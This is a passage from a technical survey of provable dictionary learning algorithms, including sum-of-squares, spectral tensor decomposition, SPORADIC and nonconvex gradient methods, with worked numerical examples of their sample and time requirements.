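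By the same reasoning, an inequality holds for pseudo-distributions as well as real ones if its proof uses only the fact that squares of low-degree polynomials are nonnegative. Barak and colleagues therefore analyse their algorithm as if it had a real distribution, then rewrite each step as a proof of this type. For example, the bound on Σ⟨aᵢ, u⟩^d above uses the largest of the ⟨aᵢ, u⟩², which is not a polynomial. They replace this maximum with a sum of high powers, whose exponents are of order log m, and derive the resulting inequality by repeatedly applying xy ≤ ½x² + ½y², which holds because (x − y)² is nonnegative.

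### From a pseudo-distribution to one column

One cannot sample a vector from a pseudo-distribution, because it may not correspond to any actual distribution. Even if it does, its second moments may not single out a column. The best distribution may put equal weight on all the columns and their negatives, in which case the second-moment matrix Ẽ[uuᵀ] is the average of all the aᵢaᵢᵀ and its top eigenvector mixes many columns.

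The algorithm uses random reweighting to single out one column. It multiplies t random linear functions of u to form W(u) = ⟨g₁, u⟩⟨g₂, u⟩⋯⟨gₜ, u⟩, where the gⱼ are Gaussian vectors, and computes the top eigenvector of Ẽ[W(u)² uuᵀ]. For a uniform distribution over the columns, this matrix is the average of W(aᵢ)²aᵢaᵢᵀ. The weight W(aᵢ)² averages 1 for every column, but occasionally one column's weight is far larger than the others.

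For m = 20,000, ten random functions are enough. If all ten exceed 2 in absolute value at a₁, the weight of a₁ is at least 4¹⁰, about a million, while the other columns have an expected total weight of about 20,000. The top eigenvector is then close to a₁. Each function exceeds 2 in absolute value at a₁ with probability 4.6%, so all ten do so about once in 26 trillion attempts, and this happens at some column about once in 1.3 billion attempts. Evaluating P at the result shows whether an attempt succeeded. The number of attempts needed grows as a fixed power of m.

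The size of the semidefinite program is the larger problem. W² has degree 20, so the algorithm needs a pseudo-distribution of degree at least 22, whose matrix has more than 10³⁶ rows at n = 10,000. The degree grows with log m because t must, so the running time is a quasi-polynomial n^O(log n).

Sparser codes avoid this growth because the samples can supply the weights. The algorithm replaces the random functions with the product ⟨y₁, u⟩²⟨y₂, u⟩²⋯⟨yₜ, u⟩² for a few random samples. If all the samples contain a₁, each factor is on average about 1/(τσ) times as large at a₁ as at a typical other column, which is 50 times for τ = 0.01 and σ = 2. Three samples are then enough for m = 20,000, since 50³ = 125,000 exceeds m. When θ = 0.01, about 2% of random triples share a column. The 2015 initialization method of Arora, Ge and colleagues similarly weights samples by their inner products with two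 chosen samples.

In general, t must be about log m/log(1/τ). If τ = n^(−δ) and m is proportional to n, then t is about 1/δ, a constant, so the algorithm runs in polynomial time.

The algorithm finds the remaining columns by solving the program again with an added constraint that keeps u away from every vector already found. Each round finds a new column, so the algorithm stops after at most m rounds.

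### What the theorem guarantees

For any fixed ε, σ and δ, Barak and colleagues' polynomial-time theorem applies to every dictionary A with ‖A‖² ≤ σ and every (d, n^(−δ))-nice distribution of codes, provided d is a large enough constant. When m is proportional to n, k can be as large as n^(1−δ) for any δ > 0, compared with √n for clustering. If a small constant τ replaces n^(−δ), k can be proportional to n, but the running time becomes n^O(log n). Both versions work without an initial estimate of the dictionary, use a number of samples polynomial in n, and succeed with probability at least 0.9.

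The dictionary need not be incoherent. Two columns may be nearly parallel, in which case one output vector may approximate both. The algorithm guarantees that every column has an output vector near it and every output vector has a column near it, which is weaker than the one-to-one matching in the clustering theorems. Two unit vectors are near each other if their squared inner product is at least 1 − ε, which puts them within a distance of about √ε after choosing the sign. For ε = 0.1, this allows a distance of about 0.32, or an angle of about 18 degrees.

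The theorem's "small constant" τ must be below about ((log σ)/ε) raised to the power −O((log σ)/ε) (the published statements omit the minus sign in the exponent). With σ = 2, ε = 0.1 and d = 16, the noise bound τσ^d d^d is below 1 only when τ is below 10⁻²⁴. Barak and colleagues note that d^d can be replaced by about d^(d/2), which raises the threshold to about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵. A Bernoulli-Gaussian code would then need m above 10¹⁴ to have one nonzero on average. The actual noise in the earlier table is much smaller than the bound, so the method may tolerate denser codes than the proof allows. Barak and colleagues describe the algorithm as efficient only in the asymptotic sense.

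### Polynomial time at constant relative sparsity

Ma, Shi and Steurer (2016), in *Polynomial-time tensor decompositions with sum-of-squares*, removed the log n from the exponent of the running time. They kept the reduction to a noisy tensor and changed how the algorithm extracts a column from the pseudo-distribution.

Their method uses an old algorithm, usually credited to Robert Jennrich, that decomposes a noiseless tensor with linearly independent components. When the components are orthogonal, the algorithm sums the layers of the tensor Σaᵢ^⊗3, weighted by the entries of a random Gaussian vector g. This gives the matrix Σ⟨g, aᵢ⟩aᵢaᵢᵀ, whose eigenvectors are the columns aᵢ. The corresponding matrix for a pseudo-distribution is Ẽ[⟨g, u⟩uuᵀ]. The method uses one random function instead of order log m of them, so the degree need not grow with m. The top eigenvector can pick out a column even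 if its weight is only slightly larger than the others'.

When one column's term in the matrix is only slightly larger than the others, a small error can change the top eigenvector. Suppose the columns are 10,000 perpendicular vectors, and the pseudo-distribution is uniform over the vectors aᵢ + 0.1w for one fixed direction w. Each of these vectors is close to a column, so the solution looks acceptable. But each column contributes a term of size about 1/10,000 to the matrix, while the shared error w contributes about 0.1³ = 1/1,000 because it is present in every vector. The top eigenvector is then only weakly correlated with any single column.

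Ma and colleagues exclude such solutions by also requiring that no eigenvalue of Ẽ[uuᵀ] exceed 1/m. The example violates this because the average of ⟨w, u⟩² is about 0.01, a hundred times the limit. They describe the constraint, which forces the weight to spread evenly over the columns, as a substitute for requiring maximum entropy. With it, the top eigenvector is close to a column with probability at least 1/poly(n), so repeating the step polynomially many times finds one.

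The columns of an overcomplete dictionary cannot all be perpendicular, so the algorithm works with their tensor powers. The inner product of aᵢ^⊗r and aⱼ^⊗r is ⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩^r, so columns with an inner product of 0.5 have tenth tensor powers with an inner product of about 0.001.

Their dictionary theorem requires a bound σ on ‖A‖, moments of order d at least a constant times (log σ)/η, and a (d, τ)-nice distribution with τ ≤ d^(−O(d)). The algorithm uses n^O(d) samples and n^O(d) time to return vectors within O(√η) of the columns. The exponent no longer depends on n, and Ma and colleagues describe this as the first polynomial-time algorithm for overcomplete dictionaries at constant relative sparsity. The underlying tensor theorem gives a weaker bound on the required order, log σ times an unspecified power of 1/ε. The limit on τ is as strict as before.

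### Spectral steps in place of the semidefinite program

Most of the computation in both algorithms goes into solving a very large semidefinite program. Hopkins, Schramm and colleagues (2015), in *Fast spectral algorithms from sum-of-squares proofs*, had shown that eigenvector computations can replace this step for random tensors and for the planted sparse vector problem. Schramm and Steurer (2017), in *Fast and robust tensor decomposition with applications to dictionary learning*, did the same for dictionaries with orthogonal columns, using only fourth moments. The noise in this setting is not random, so their proof has to handle worst-case noise.

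The fourth moments of y form an n² × n² matrix, in which the signal Σaᵢ^⊗4 has m eigenvalues equal to 1. Pairs of columns that occur together add three error terms. Two of them have spectral norm at most τ, so subtracting a slightly larger threshold from every eigenvalue and setting the negative ones to zero mostly removes them. The third can be much larger than the signal. For independent codes with τ = 0.01 and m = 10,000, its top eigenvalue is about 100.

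Rearranging the matrix and thresholding a second time removes the large term. Each entry of the matrix has four indices, two for the row and two for the column. Swapping the second row index with the first column index leaves the signal unchanged, because the signal is symmetric in all four, but turns the large term into one of the small terms, which thresholding removes.

After one more correction, the remaining tensor is close enough to the signal for Jennrich's method. The algorithm reshapes the tensor as an n³ × n matrix in two ways, and each time reduces any singular value above 1 to 1. This keeps errors from overwhelming the random combination of layers. The semidefinite program would impose all of these constraints at once. Schramm and Steurer impose a few of them in sequence, using only eigenvector and singular vector computations, and prove that the result is good enough.

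The guarantee applies when τ is below a universal constant. The algorithm uses m³ samples, up to logarithmic factors, and runs in time of order m³n⁴. It recovers 99% of the columns, with squared inner products of at least 1 − O(τ) with the true columns. For m = n = 100, that is about a million samples and 10¹⁴ operations. For n = 10,000, the fourth-moment tensor alone has 10¹⁶ entries. Schramm and Steurer suspect that m² samples would be enough. If the dictionary's columns are linearly independent but not orthogonal, the algorithm needs additional samples, and their number grows polynomially with the condition number of AAᵀ.

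The method fails when m exceeds n, since the columns are then linearly dependent. *A Robust Spectral Algorithm for Overcomplete Tensor Decomposition* (Hopkins, 2022) gives a spectral algorithm for fourth-order tensors with up to n² components, under an algebraic condition that nearly all such tensors meet. It is comparably robust to a similar sum-of-squares algorithm by Ma and colleagues, which tolerates noise only up to a limit set by a condition number. For randomly perturbed columns, their bound on that number is polynomial in n, so the algorithm is not guaranteed to tolerate the constant noise that dense codes produce.

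### The price of accuracy

Arora, Ge and colleagues objected in 2015 that the resources needed by the sum-of-squares approach grow steeply as the allowed error shrinks. With k = 10, reaching the usual target error of 1/k requires ε = 0.01, and with σ = 2 the bound above first drops below 1 at d = 140. The number of samples is n^O(d), so the exponent grows roughly as k². Novikov (2022) similarly objects in *Dictionary Learning for the Almost-Linear Sparsity Regime* that sum-of-squares methods need more than polynomial time to reach an error that shrinks with the dimension.

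Barak and colleagues had anticipated this, noting that without incoherence, and with codes that are only approximately sparse, the samples do not determine the columns exactly, so no algorithm could be arbitrarily accurate under their assumptions. A rough estimate is enough for some uses, such as deciding whether a given column is active in a sample. Where stronger assumptions hold, a local method can start from the output and improve it with little computation.

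Theorems only partly support the last part of this reply. The proofs for the neurally plausible rule and NOODL need a starting estimate within order 1/log n of the true dictionary, or about 0.11 at n = 10,000. The general theorem needs moments of order about 120 to reach this accuracy, and that order grows as log² n, so the combined running time is not polynomial. For incoherent dictionaries, where no two columns have an inner product above ρ in absolute value, another theorem of Ma and colleagues needs moments of order only (1 + log σ)/log(1/ρ) times log(1/η), where η is the target for the squared error. With σ = 2, ρ = 0.1 and η = 0.01, this is about 3 before constants, while the general theorem's (log σ)/η is about 69. But the noise in the tensor adds to the squared error, so τ must shrink with the target.

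Those two theorems for the local methods also require k below about √n/(μ log n). A sum-of-squares start followed by either method therefore has a full proof only for codes about as sparse as those clustering already handles.

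## A spectral method for nearly linear sparsity

By 2022, no polynomial-time algorithm for overcomplete dictionaries could both handle k far above √n and reach an error that shrinks as n grows. Novikov and White then gave one that does both, called SPORADIC (Sparse Oracle Dictionary Learning). An earlier algorithm had handled similar values of k, but for a different class of dictionaries and in more than polynomial time.

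### Features that stand out on their own pixels

Once k is well above √m, almost any two samples share several columns, so testing whether they share one is not useful. In *More algorithms for provable dictionary learning*, Arora, Bhaskara and colleagues (2014) compare coordinates of the samples instead. They call the coordinates of y "pixels" and the columns of A "features". A feature is individually recoverable if combinations of other features are unlikely to change its pixels in the same way.

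For example, suppose there are 10,000 pixels and 10,000 columns. Each column is 1 on 50 random pixels and 0 elsewhere, and is active with probability 0.02 and coefficient 1, so k is about 200. Each pixel then has a mean and standard deviation of about 1. When a₁ is active, its 50 pixels each rise by 1, which is too little to notice on any single pixel. But their average has a standard deviation of about 0.14, so it rises by seven standard deviations, and a₁ is individually recoverable.

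Now suppose that 500 other columns each cover half of those 50 pixels. About ten of them are active in a typical sample, and the average over the pixels fluctuates by about 1.6 between samples. The extra 1 from a₁ is smaller than this fluctuation, so a₁ can no longer be recovered individually.

This definition is hard to use in a proof, so the theorem uses a stricter condition on the entries of A. Once A is scaled so that every pixel averages 1, each column must have at least d entries above some constant, where d is at least of order log² n. Any two columns may overlap on at most order d/log² n of their larger entries. The codes are independent zeros and ones with θ below order 1/log^2.5 n, though the nonzeros may also vary between 1 and a constant. A second theorem allows negative entries in A if the small entries add little variance.

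The algorithm tries every set of about log² n pixels and keeps those whose sum jumps in a fraction θ of the samples. Some of these sets respond to two columns. To separate them from the sets that respond to one, the algorithm averages the samples in which each set jumps and finds the d pixels that rise the most. It then measures how strongly those d pixels jump together. The group that jumps together most strongly must belong to a single column, because two columns overlap so little that a mixed group would leave out some of the strong pixels of each.

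The resulting dictionary reproduces typical samples to within n^(−C) in every pixel, for a constant C. But trying all the sets takes time n^O(log² n). For n = 10,000, with the constants set to 1, there are about 10²¹¹ sets of 85 pixels.

Dense random dictionaries do not satisfy the condition, because each pixel mixes all m columns and scaling the pixels to variance 1 leaves entries of only about 1/√k. Arora, Bhaskara and colleagues consider the condition reasonable, since a real feature probably does not involve most pixels. However, it excludes the standard examples of RIP dictionaries, which SPORADIC covers.

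### Weighting samples by their similarity to one sample

SPORADIC goes back to inner products between samples, but does not use them to decide whether two samples share a column. (Novikov and White write M, K, s and N for n, m, k and p.) It fixes one sample y₀ and computes

Σ₀ = average of ⟨y₀, y⟩² yyᵀ

over the other samples. The 2015 initialization method of Arora, Ge and colleagues weights by two samples to single out one shared column. Weighting by the square of a single inner product favours all k columns of y₀ at once, and the aim is to find the k-dimensional space that they span.

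If the nonzeros are ±1, expanding the average leaves only terms in which the code entries pair up. With θ = k/m and v = AAᵀy₀, and ignoring small corrections, this gives

Σ₀/θ = Σ⟨y₀, aᵢ⟩² aᵢaᵢᵀ + θ‖Aᵀy₀‖² AAᵀ + θvvᵀ.

The first term contains the signal. If aᵢ is active in y₀, then ⟨y₀, aᵢ⟩² is close to 1, so the active columns contribute k eigenvalues near 1, whose eigenvectors span the desired space. For an inactive column, ⟨y₀, aᵢ⟩² is only about k/n, and all the inactive columns together add about mk/n². With n = 10,000, m = 20,000 and k = 200, mk/n² is 0.04.

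The third term is harmless if AAᵀ is close to a multiple of the identity, because v then points along y₀, which already lies in the space. The second term contains almost no information about which columns y₀ uses, but its eigenvalues average about mk²/n², or 8 in the example. If they were all equal, the term would be a multiple of the identity and would not change the eigenvectors of Σ₀. But for a random dictionary with m = 2n, the eigenvalues of AAᵀ range from about 0.17 to 5.8, so those of the second term range from about 0.7 to 23. The leading eigenvectors of Σ₀ would depend mostly on the dictionary as a whole and hardly on y₀.

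The algorithm can remove the second term without knowing A, because the ordinary covariance of the samples, the average of yyᵀ, equals θAAᵀ. It subtracts the multiple of this covariance that best fits Σ₀, then takes the k leading eigenvectors of what remains.

### The number of samples as k grows

This subtraction leaves some sampling error. Averaging p random terms estimates a matrix like Σ₀ with an error of about √(n/p) times its size. Relative to a signal of size 1, the background has size mk²/n², so the error is (mk²/n²)√(n/p). It drops below the signal when p exceeds m²k⁴/n³. Doubling k makes the background four times larger, so reducing the error to the same level takes 16 times as many samples.

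The proof also requires p to exceed k¹⁰/n⁶, because for the subtraction it bounds the covariance error summed over all entries, not just in the worst direction. The table gives both requirements for n = 10,000 and m = 20,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| k | Background relative to signal | m²k⁴/n³ | k¹⁰/n⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 40,000 | below 1 |
| 200 | 8 | 640,000 | below 1 |
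| 500 | 50 | 25 million | about 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 400 million | 1 million |
| 2,000 | 800 | 6.4 billion | 1 billion |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 250 billion | 10 trillion |

The second requirement exceeds the first once k reaches about 2,700. When k and m are both proportional to n, up to logarithms, the first grows as n³ and the second as n⁴. Novikov and White believe that a better way of removing the background would reduce the total to about n³.

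### From subspaces to columns

If two samples have exactly one column in common, their subspaces intersect in the line along that column. In the example, two samples share k²/m = 2 columns on average and three share only 0.02, so the algorithm has to intersect three subspaces. In general, it uses groups of ℓ samples, where ℓ is the smallest integer with (k/m)^ℓ < 1/(2m).

Estimated subspaces never intersect exactly, so the algorithm looks for directions in one subspace that lie close to another, and accepts a group only if it finds exactly one such direction. Close directions are easy to identify because unrelated subspaces are far apart. For example, the closest directions in two random 200-dimensional subspaces of a 10,000-dimensional space are about 74 degrees apart, while the cutoff in the proof and the experiments is 30 degrees.

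Novikov and White state that order m log m separate groups suffice to find every column. That can be too few by a factor of up to m/k, because rounding ℓ up to an integer makes a group less likely to share a column. In the example, three random samples share a given column with probability one in a million, so finding all 20,000 columns takes about 10 million groups, while their formula gives 1.6 million at its lowest setting. In the densest regime of the theorem, the missing factor is only a power of log n, and the running time remains polynomial.

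### Recovering the supports and signs exactly

The columns found this way are approximate, with an error that shrinks like a power of 1/log n, which Novikov and White call barely better than constant. That is still accurate enough to determine which columns each sample uses. The algorithm projects every estimated column onto every sample's subspace. The projection has length near 1 if the column is active in that sample, and about √(k/n) otherwise, or 0.14 in the example. If the estimated columns and subspaces are all within 1/8 of the truth, a cutoff of ½ identifies every sample's active columns exactly.

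The next step, oracle refinement, averages yyᵀ over the samples that contain aᵢ. The result is close to aᵢaᵢᵀ + θAAᵀ. Subtracting the covariance again leaves a matrix whose top eigenvector is an improved estimate of aᵢ. The error of this estimate is of order m/n^(3/2), or 0.02 in the example, however many samples there are.

This is accurate enough to recover the signs of the coefficients. A sample has length at most 1.5√k, so an error of 3/(8√k) in the column changes its inner product with the sample by at most 9/16. The sample's other columns contribute at most 1/8, so the two errors together are too small to flip the sign of the ±1 from aᵢ. At k = 200, the permitted error is 0.027.

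Oracle averaging then flips the sign of the samples that contain −aᵢ and averages them with those that contain aᵢ. About pk/m samples contain aᵢ with either sign, and the other columns in each have a combined length of about √k, so k cancels out and the error is about √(m/p). The estimate is as accurate as if someone had revealed all the supports and signs in advance, which is called the oracle property. The error can be made arbitrarily small, but it shrinks slowly with more samples. Reaching the usual target of 1/k takes about mk² samples, or 800 million in the example. If the nonzeros are known to be ±1, the supports and signs determine the codes exactly, and solving a linear system gives A without error.

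A 2023 conference paper by Novikov and White presented the subspace method with error that decays as n grows. The expanded version contains the full algorithm and the theorem below.

### The theorem

For large enough n, SPORADIC recovers A with high probability, with an error of at most about √(m/p), up to a factor of √(log n), under the following conditions, where C and c stand for large and small constants.

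1. Each support is a uniformly random set of k positions. The nonzeros are independent and symmetric, with sizes between two positive constants. The proof is written for ±1.
2. A has a RIP constant δ₂ₖ of at most order √(k/n) log n and below 1/8. Its inner products are at most order log n/√n, and AAᵀ differs from (m/n)I by at most order √(m/n) in any direction. Random dictionaries satisfy all three with high probability.
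3. The sizes satisfy m ≥ Cn log² n, mk ≤ cn²/log⁴ n, m√k ≤ cn^(3/2) and k² ≥ Cm log p.
4. The number of samples p is at least C times the largest of mn log n, m²k⁴ log⁵ n/n³ and k¹⁰ log³ n/n⁶.

The algorithm needs no starting estimate. The theorem allows k up to slightly below n/log⁶ n, and m must then be slightly above n log² n. The lower limit on m ensures that v points nearly along y₀, since AAᵀ deviates from a multiple of the identity by a relative amount of about √(n/m). A wider dictionary requires sparser codes. Because k also has a lower limit, the theorem does not cover codes as sparse as those that clustering handles.

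The allowed sparsity is nearly linear only in the limit of very large n. At n = 10,000, with natural logarithms and constants of 1, the theorem requires m to be at least 850,000 and mk to be at most 14,000, so no k meets both conditions. With the same assumptions, n/log⁶ n exceeds √n only when n is above about 10²⁰.

The main term of the running time is of order p²n², which is polynomial but large. Computing a subspace for each of 640,000 samples at n = 10,000 takes about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations. The sum-of-squares algorithm would need far more at the same n.

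SPORADIC's assumption about the supports is even stronger than those behind the sum-of-squares guarantees, which *Towards Learning Sparsely Used Dictionaries with Arbitrary Supports* (2018) had already called strong. Novikov and White list relaxing it as future work. The assumption matters because the signal is small compared with the background. Suppose θ = 0.01 and a column inactive in y₀ occurs with each of eleven active columns ten times as often as it would under independence. These correlations add as much weight to the column's direction in Σ₀ as being active would, so the algorithm could mistake it for one of the columns of y₀.

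Novikov and White expect the results to extend to Bernoulli-Gaussian codes with minimal changes, but this seems doubtful for the oracle property. An active column with coefficient x₀ contributes a signal of size x₀². About 8% of Gaussian coefficients are below 0.1 in absolute value, so their signals are below 0.01. Recovering the supports exactly would therefore need far more samples, and for any fixed number of samples, some coefficients would be too small to detect.

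### Simulations

Novikov and White ran two experiments on synthetic data without noise. Both used m = 2n, which is narrower than the theorem allows.

The first experiment measured the largest k at which the subspace method still worked, starting from n = 500 and p = 30,000 samples. For each dimension, it tested 50 samples from each of five dictionaries, in pairs constructed to share at least one column. The method succeeded if the average inner product between estimated and true columns was above 0.95, a distance of about 0.32, and fewer than 8% of the intersections were wrongly accepted or rejected. The largest k grew in proportion to n when p grew as n⁴, and more slowly when p grew as n² or n³. This agrees with the theorem but does not show that every method needs n⁴ samples.

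The second experiment compared the stages at n = 300 and m = 600, with between 10,000 and 22,000 samples. It measured errors only on columns that the first stage had found correctly. With enough samples, oracle averaging did as well as averaging with the true supports and signs, for which √(m/p) predicts an error of about 0.24 with 10,000 samples and 0.17 with 22,000. Oracle refinement did slightly better than both at every sample size, which Novikov and White had not expected. This may be partly because refinement returns unit vectors, while the published averaging step does not rescale its output. Novikov and White leave open whether averaging would do better than refinement with more samples or is unnecessary.

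## Gradient descent on nonconvex objectives without bad local minima

SPORADIC never descends a nonconvex objective, and alternating minimization has guarantees only when it starts close to A. Yet practitioners often succeed from random starts. In *Complete Dictionary Recovery over the Sphere*, Sun, Qu and Wright (2015) cut a 512 × 512 photograph into 4,096 patches of 8 × 8 pixels and fitted an orthogonal dictionary, a square one with perpendicular columns of length one, by alternating minimization from 100 random starts. The final ℓ1 norms of the codes differed by less than 0.1% across starts, and the same happened with the other photographs they tried. They also proved that, for square dictionaries and random sparse codes, a closely related objective has no bad local minima.

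### What makes a landscape benign

The objective defines a height at each point q of the unit sphere. At a critical point, the slope along the sphere is zero in every direction, so the point may be a local minimum, a local maximum or a saddle. The landscape is benign if every local minimum is a solution, here a column of A up to sign, and every other critical point has a direction in which the surface curves downward.

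The second condition excludes flat saddles. At the origin, the surface x² − y² curves downward along y, so its quadratic approximation also decreases along y. The surface x² − y⁴ falls along y too, but its curvature in that direction is zero at the origin, so its quadratic approximation is flat along y. Without some such condition, even finding a local minimum of a nonconvex function is NP-hard in general.

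### The objective on a circle

Suppose first that A is orthogonal. Then qᵀY = (Aᵀq)ᵀX, so choosing q = aᵢ gives row i of X. The rows of X are the sparsest vectors in the row space, and Sun and colleagues look for them by minimizing the average of |⟨q, y⟩| over the samples, subject to ‖q‖ = 1. ER-SpUD minimizes the same ℓ1 norm under a linear constraint, which makes it a linear program, but the constraint ‖q‖ = 1 makes Sun and colleagues' problem nonconvex.

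For n = 2 one can write the landscape down. Let the columns be (1, 0) and (0, 1), let the codes follow the Bernoulli-Gaussian model, and let q = (cos φ, sin φ). If both code entries are nonzero, ⟨q, y⟩ is a standard Gaussian whatever the angle. If only one is nonzero, the average of |⟨q, y⟩| is proportional to |cos φ| or |sin φ|. With unlimited samples, and after division by the constant θ√(2/π), the objective is

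θ + (1 − θ)(|cos φ| + |sin φ|).

The table gives its values for θ = 0.2.

| Angle φ | Objective | Slope per radian | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | jumps from −0.80 to 0.80 | kink |
| 5° | 1.07 | 0.73 | −0.87 |
| 15° | 1.18 | 0.57 | −0.98 |
| 30° | 1.29 | 0.29 | −1.09 |
| 45° | 1.33 | 0 | −1.13 |
| 60° | 1.29 | −0.29 | −1.09 |
| 75° | 1.18 | −0.57 | −0.98 |
| 90° | 1.00 | jumps from −0.80 to 0.80 | kink |

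The pattern repeats every 90 degrees, so the only minima are the two columns and their negatives. The only other critical points are the maxima halfway between them, and the surface curves downward there.

In three dimensions, the objective also has saddle points, such as (1, 1, 0)/√2, where it falls toward either of the first two columns and rises toward the third.

### No barrier at √n

Constraining q to the unit sphere also removes the limit on k that restricted ER-SpUD. We can take A to be the identity, since this only rotates the problem. Let q_S be the part of q on the support S of a random code. With unlimited samples, the objective is √(2/π) times the average of ‖q_S‖. Since ‖q_S‖ is at most 1, it is at least ‖q_S‖², whose average is θ. The objective is therefore at least θ√(2/π), with equality only if ‖q_S‖ is always 0 or 1, which for θ < 1 means that q has a single nonzero entry.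 So the columns are the global minima for every θ below 1.

ER-SpUD failed because a spread-out candidate had a lower objective value than a single row. Here the evenly spread vector has a value of about √(2θ/π), which is 1/√θ times a column's value, or about 3.2 times for θ = 0.1.

This argument covers only global minima and unlimited samples. To describe the whole landscape, Sun and colleagues first replace |z| with the smooth function ν log cosh(z/ν), where ν is their μ. This function stays within ν ln 2 of |z| and rounds off the kink at zero. Let r be the length of the part of q perpendicular to the nearest signed column. They prove that the shape of the surface changes with r as follows.

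- For r up to ν/(4√2), it curves upward in every direction and has one local minimum.
- From there to r = 1/(20√5), about 1.3 degrees from the column, it rises outward with a slope of at least a constant times θ.
- Beyond that, the curvature in the direction away from the column is at most −cθ, for a constant c.

These zones around the columns and their negatives together cover the sphere. There are exactly 2n local minima, each within a distance of order ν of a column or its negative. As in the two-dimensional table, nearly all of the sphere has negative curvature.

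### How many samples the proof needs

The theorem holds for θ below ½ and for ν below a constant times the smaller of θ/n and n^(−5/4). The number of samples must be at least of order

n³ log(n/(νθ))/(ν²θ²).

For constant θ and the largest permitted ν, this is about n^5.5, ignoring logarithms. Much of it comes from ν, because only samples with |⟨q, y⟩| below about ν contribute much to the curvature of the smoothed function, and each contributes about 1/ν. The curvature estimate therefore depends on a few large terms, and it has to be accurate at every point of the sphere at once.

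If A is invertible but not orthogonal, the objective is also low in directions where the data vary little, whether or not those directions give a sparse row. Sun and colleagues remove this effect by whitening the samples, which means multiplying them by (YYᵀ/(pθ))^(−1/2). With many samples, YYᵀ/(pθ) is close to AAᵀ, and (AAᵀ)^(−1/2)A is orthogonal. For example, if the columns of A are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), 53 degrees apart, whitening turns them into about (0.95, −0.32) and (0.32, 0.95), which are perpendicular.

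The whitening matrix is only an estimate, and the proof needs it to be very accurate. The number of samples rises to at least order

max(n⁴/ν⁴, n⁵/ν²) · κ⁸/θ,

where κ is the condition number of A, the ratio of the most to the least that A stretches a vector. At the largest permitted ν this is about n⁹κ⁸. For n = 100 and κ = 1 it is 10¹⁸, while uniqueness of the factorization needs only order n log n. The 2 × 2 example has κ = 2, which alone multiplies the number by 256. Novikov and White also cite the number of samples, which they put at far more than n⁸, as a main drawback of the method.

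### The trust-region method

Plain gradient descent stops at a saddle point because the gradient there is zero. Sun and colleagues instead use a Riemannian trust-region method, a second-order method whose steps follow the curved surface of the sphere.

1. Use the slope and curvature at q to build a quadratic approximation of the objective for small moves perpendicular to q.
2. Find the move of length at most Δ that minimizes this approximation. The approximation may curve downward, but a semidefinite program still solves this subproblem in polynomial time.
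3. Travel that distance along the great circle in the chosen direction.

At a saddle, the quadratic term gives a descent direction. Outside the small convex zones, every step lowers the objective by at least a fixed amount, so the number of such steps is limited. Inside a convex zone, the steps eventually become shorter than Δ, and each one then roughly squares the error. *Complete Dictionary Recovery over the Sphere II* (2015) proves that the method reaches a local minimum from any starting point.

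For constant θ and the largest ν, the bound on the number of steps is of order n¹¹, ignoring logarithms, which is 10²² for n = 100. In practice, Sun and colleagues needed 20 to 50 steps at about this size, using a version that adjusts Δ as it runs. They say they aimed only to prove that the running time is polynomial.

Smoothing leaves the result slightly off the true column, so the method corrects it with ER-SpUD's linear program, using the estimate as r. Because this r has an inner product of at least 249/250 with the right answer, the program returns the exact row of X even when k is proportional to n. The √n barrier applied only when r was a sample or a sum of two samples. The method then restricts the search to directions perpendicular to those already found and repeats until it has every row.

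The final theorem guarantees exact recovery of A and X, with high probability, for every θ below 1/3. At n = 10,000, this allows k up to about 3,300 with enough samples, while ER-SpUD is almost certain to fail at about 300. The theorem was the first polynomial-time guarantee for complete dictionaries with k proportional to n.

The proof assumes independent Bernoulli-Gaussian codes, but Sun and colleagues also plotted the landscape for n = 3 with correlated code values. The landscape kept its shape when the codes were sparse but not when they were dense. With independent, uniformly distributed values, the columns changed from minima to maxima as θ grew, so choosing whether to minimize or maximize would require knowing θ roughly.

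### Plain gradient descent and exponentially many saddles

Gilboa, Buchanan and Wright (2018), in *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Gradient Descent*, regard the trust-region method as mostly of theoretical interest because its subproblems take a lot of computation to solve. They study ordinary gradient descent from a random start on the same smoothed objective, for orthogonal dictionaries.

Gradient descent from a random start almost never converges to a saddle, but it may pass close to one, where the slope is tiny and progress is slow. Researchers have constructed functions without flat saddles on which gradient descent takes far too long for this reason. This is a serious concern here because there are so many saddles. Gilboa and colleagues first analyse a simplified objective, the sum of ν log cosh(qᵢ/ν) over the coordinates of q, which corresponds to codes with a single nonzero entry.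 Its critical points are the nonzero vectors whose entries are all −1, 0 or 1, rescaled to length one. For n = 10 there are 59,048 critical points, made up of 20 minima, 1,024 maxima and 58,004 saddles.

The saddles do little harm because of where the negative curvature points. Let ζ be the relative gap between the largest and second-largest coordinates of q in absolute value. The starting points that lead to a saddle or maximum are exactly those with ζ = 0, and the curvature pushes q away from this set. Each gradient step therefore increases ζ by a constant factor until q nears a column. For a step size η, gradient descent comes within r of a column, measured by the largest of the other coordinates, in at most

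(C/η)(√n/r² + log(1/ζ₀))

steps, with probability at least 1 − 2 log(n)ζ₀. Here ζ₀ is a free parameter that trades speed against certainty.

With n = 10,000 and ζ₀ = 0.001, the probability is at least 98% and log(1/ζ₀) is about 7. For r = 0.1, the other term is 10,000, so the saddles contribute almost nothing to the bound. The step size must be at most of order 1/n, so the total bound is of order n^1.5/r². Gilboa and colleagues prove that gradient descent on the actual dictionary objective also reaches the neighbourhood of a column in a number of steps that grows as a low power of n.

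Bai, Jiang and Sun (2018), in *Subgradient Descent Learns Orthogonal Dictionaries*, minimize the average of |⟨q, y⟩| without smoothing and prove that a subgradient method recovers orthogonal dictionaries from random starts. At a kink, a subgradient can be any value between the slopes on either side. Dropping the smoothing removes ν from the algorithm, but steps of a fixed size would then jump back and forth across the minimum, because the slope just beside a column in the two-dimensional table is 0.80 however close q is. Subgradient methods therefore shrink their steps over time.

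### Maximizing fourth powers

Zhai, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Complete Dictionary Learning via ℓ⁴-Norm Maximization over the Orthogonal Group*, recover all the columns of an orthogonal dictionary at once. They search for the orthogonal matrix W that maximizes the sum of the fourth powers of the entries of WY, where Y is the data matrix.

The fourth power works because it grows fastest when the entries are uneven. Suppose the code entries are independent and symmetric, with average square s₂ and average fourth power s₄. For a unit vector q, and with A equal to the identity, the average of ⟨q, y⟩⁴ is

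3s₂² + (s₄ − 3s₂²)Σqᵢ⁴.

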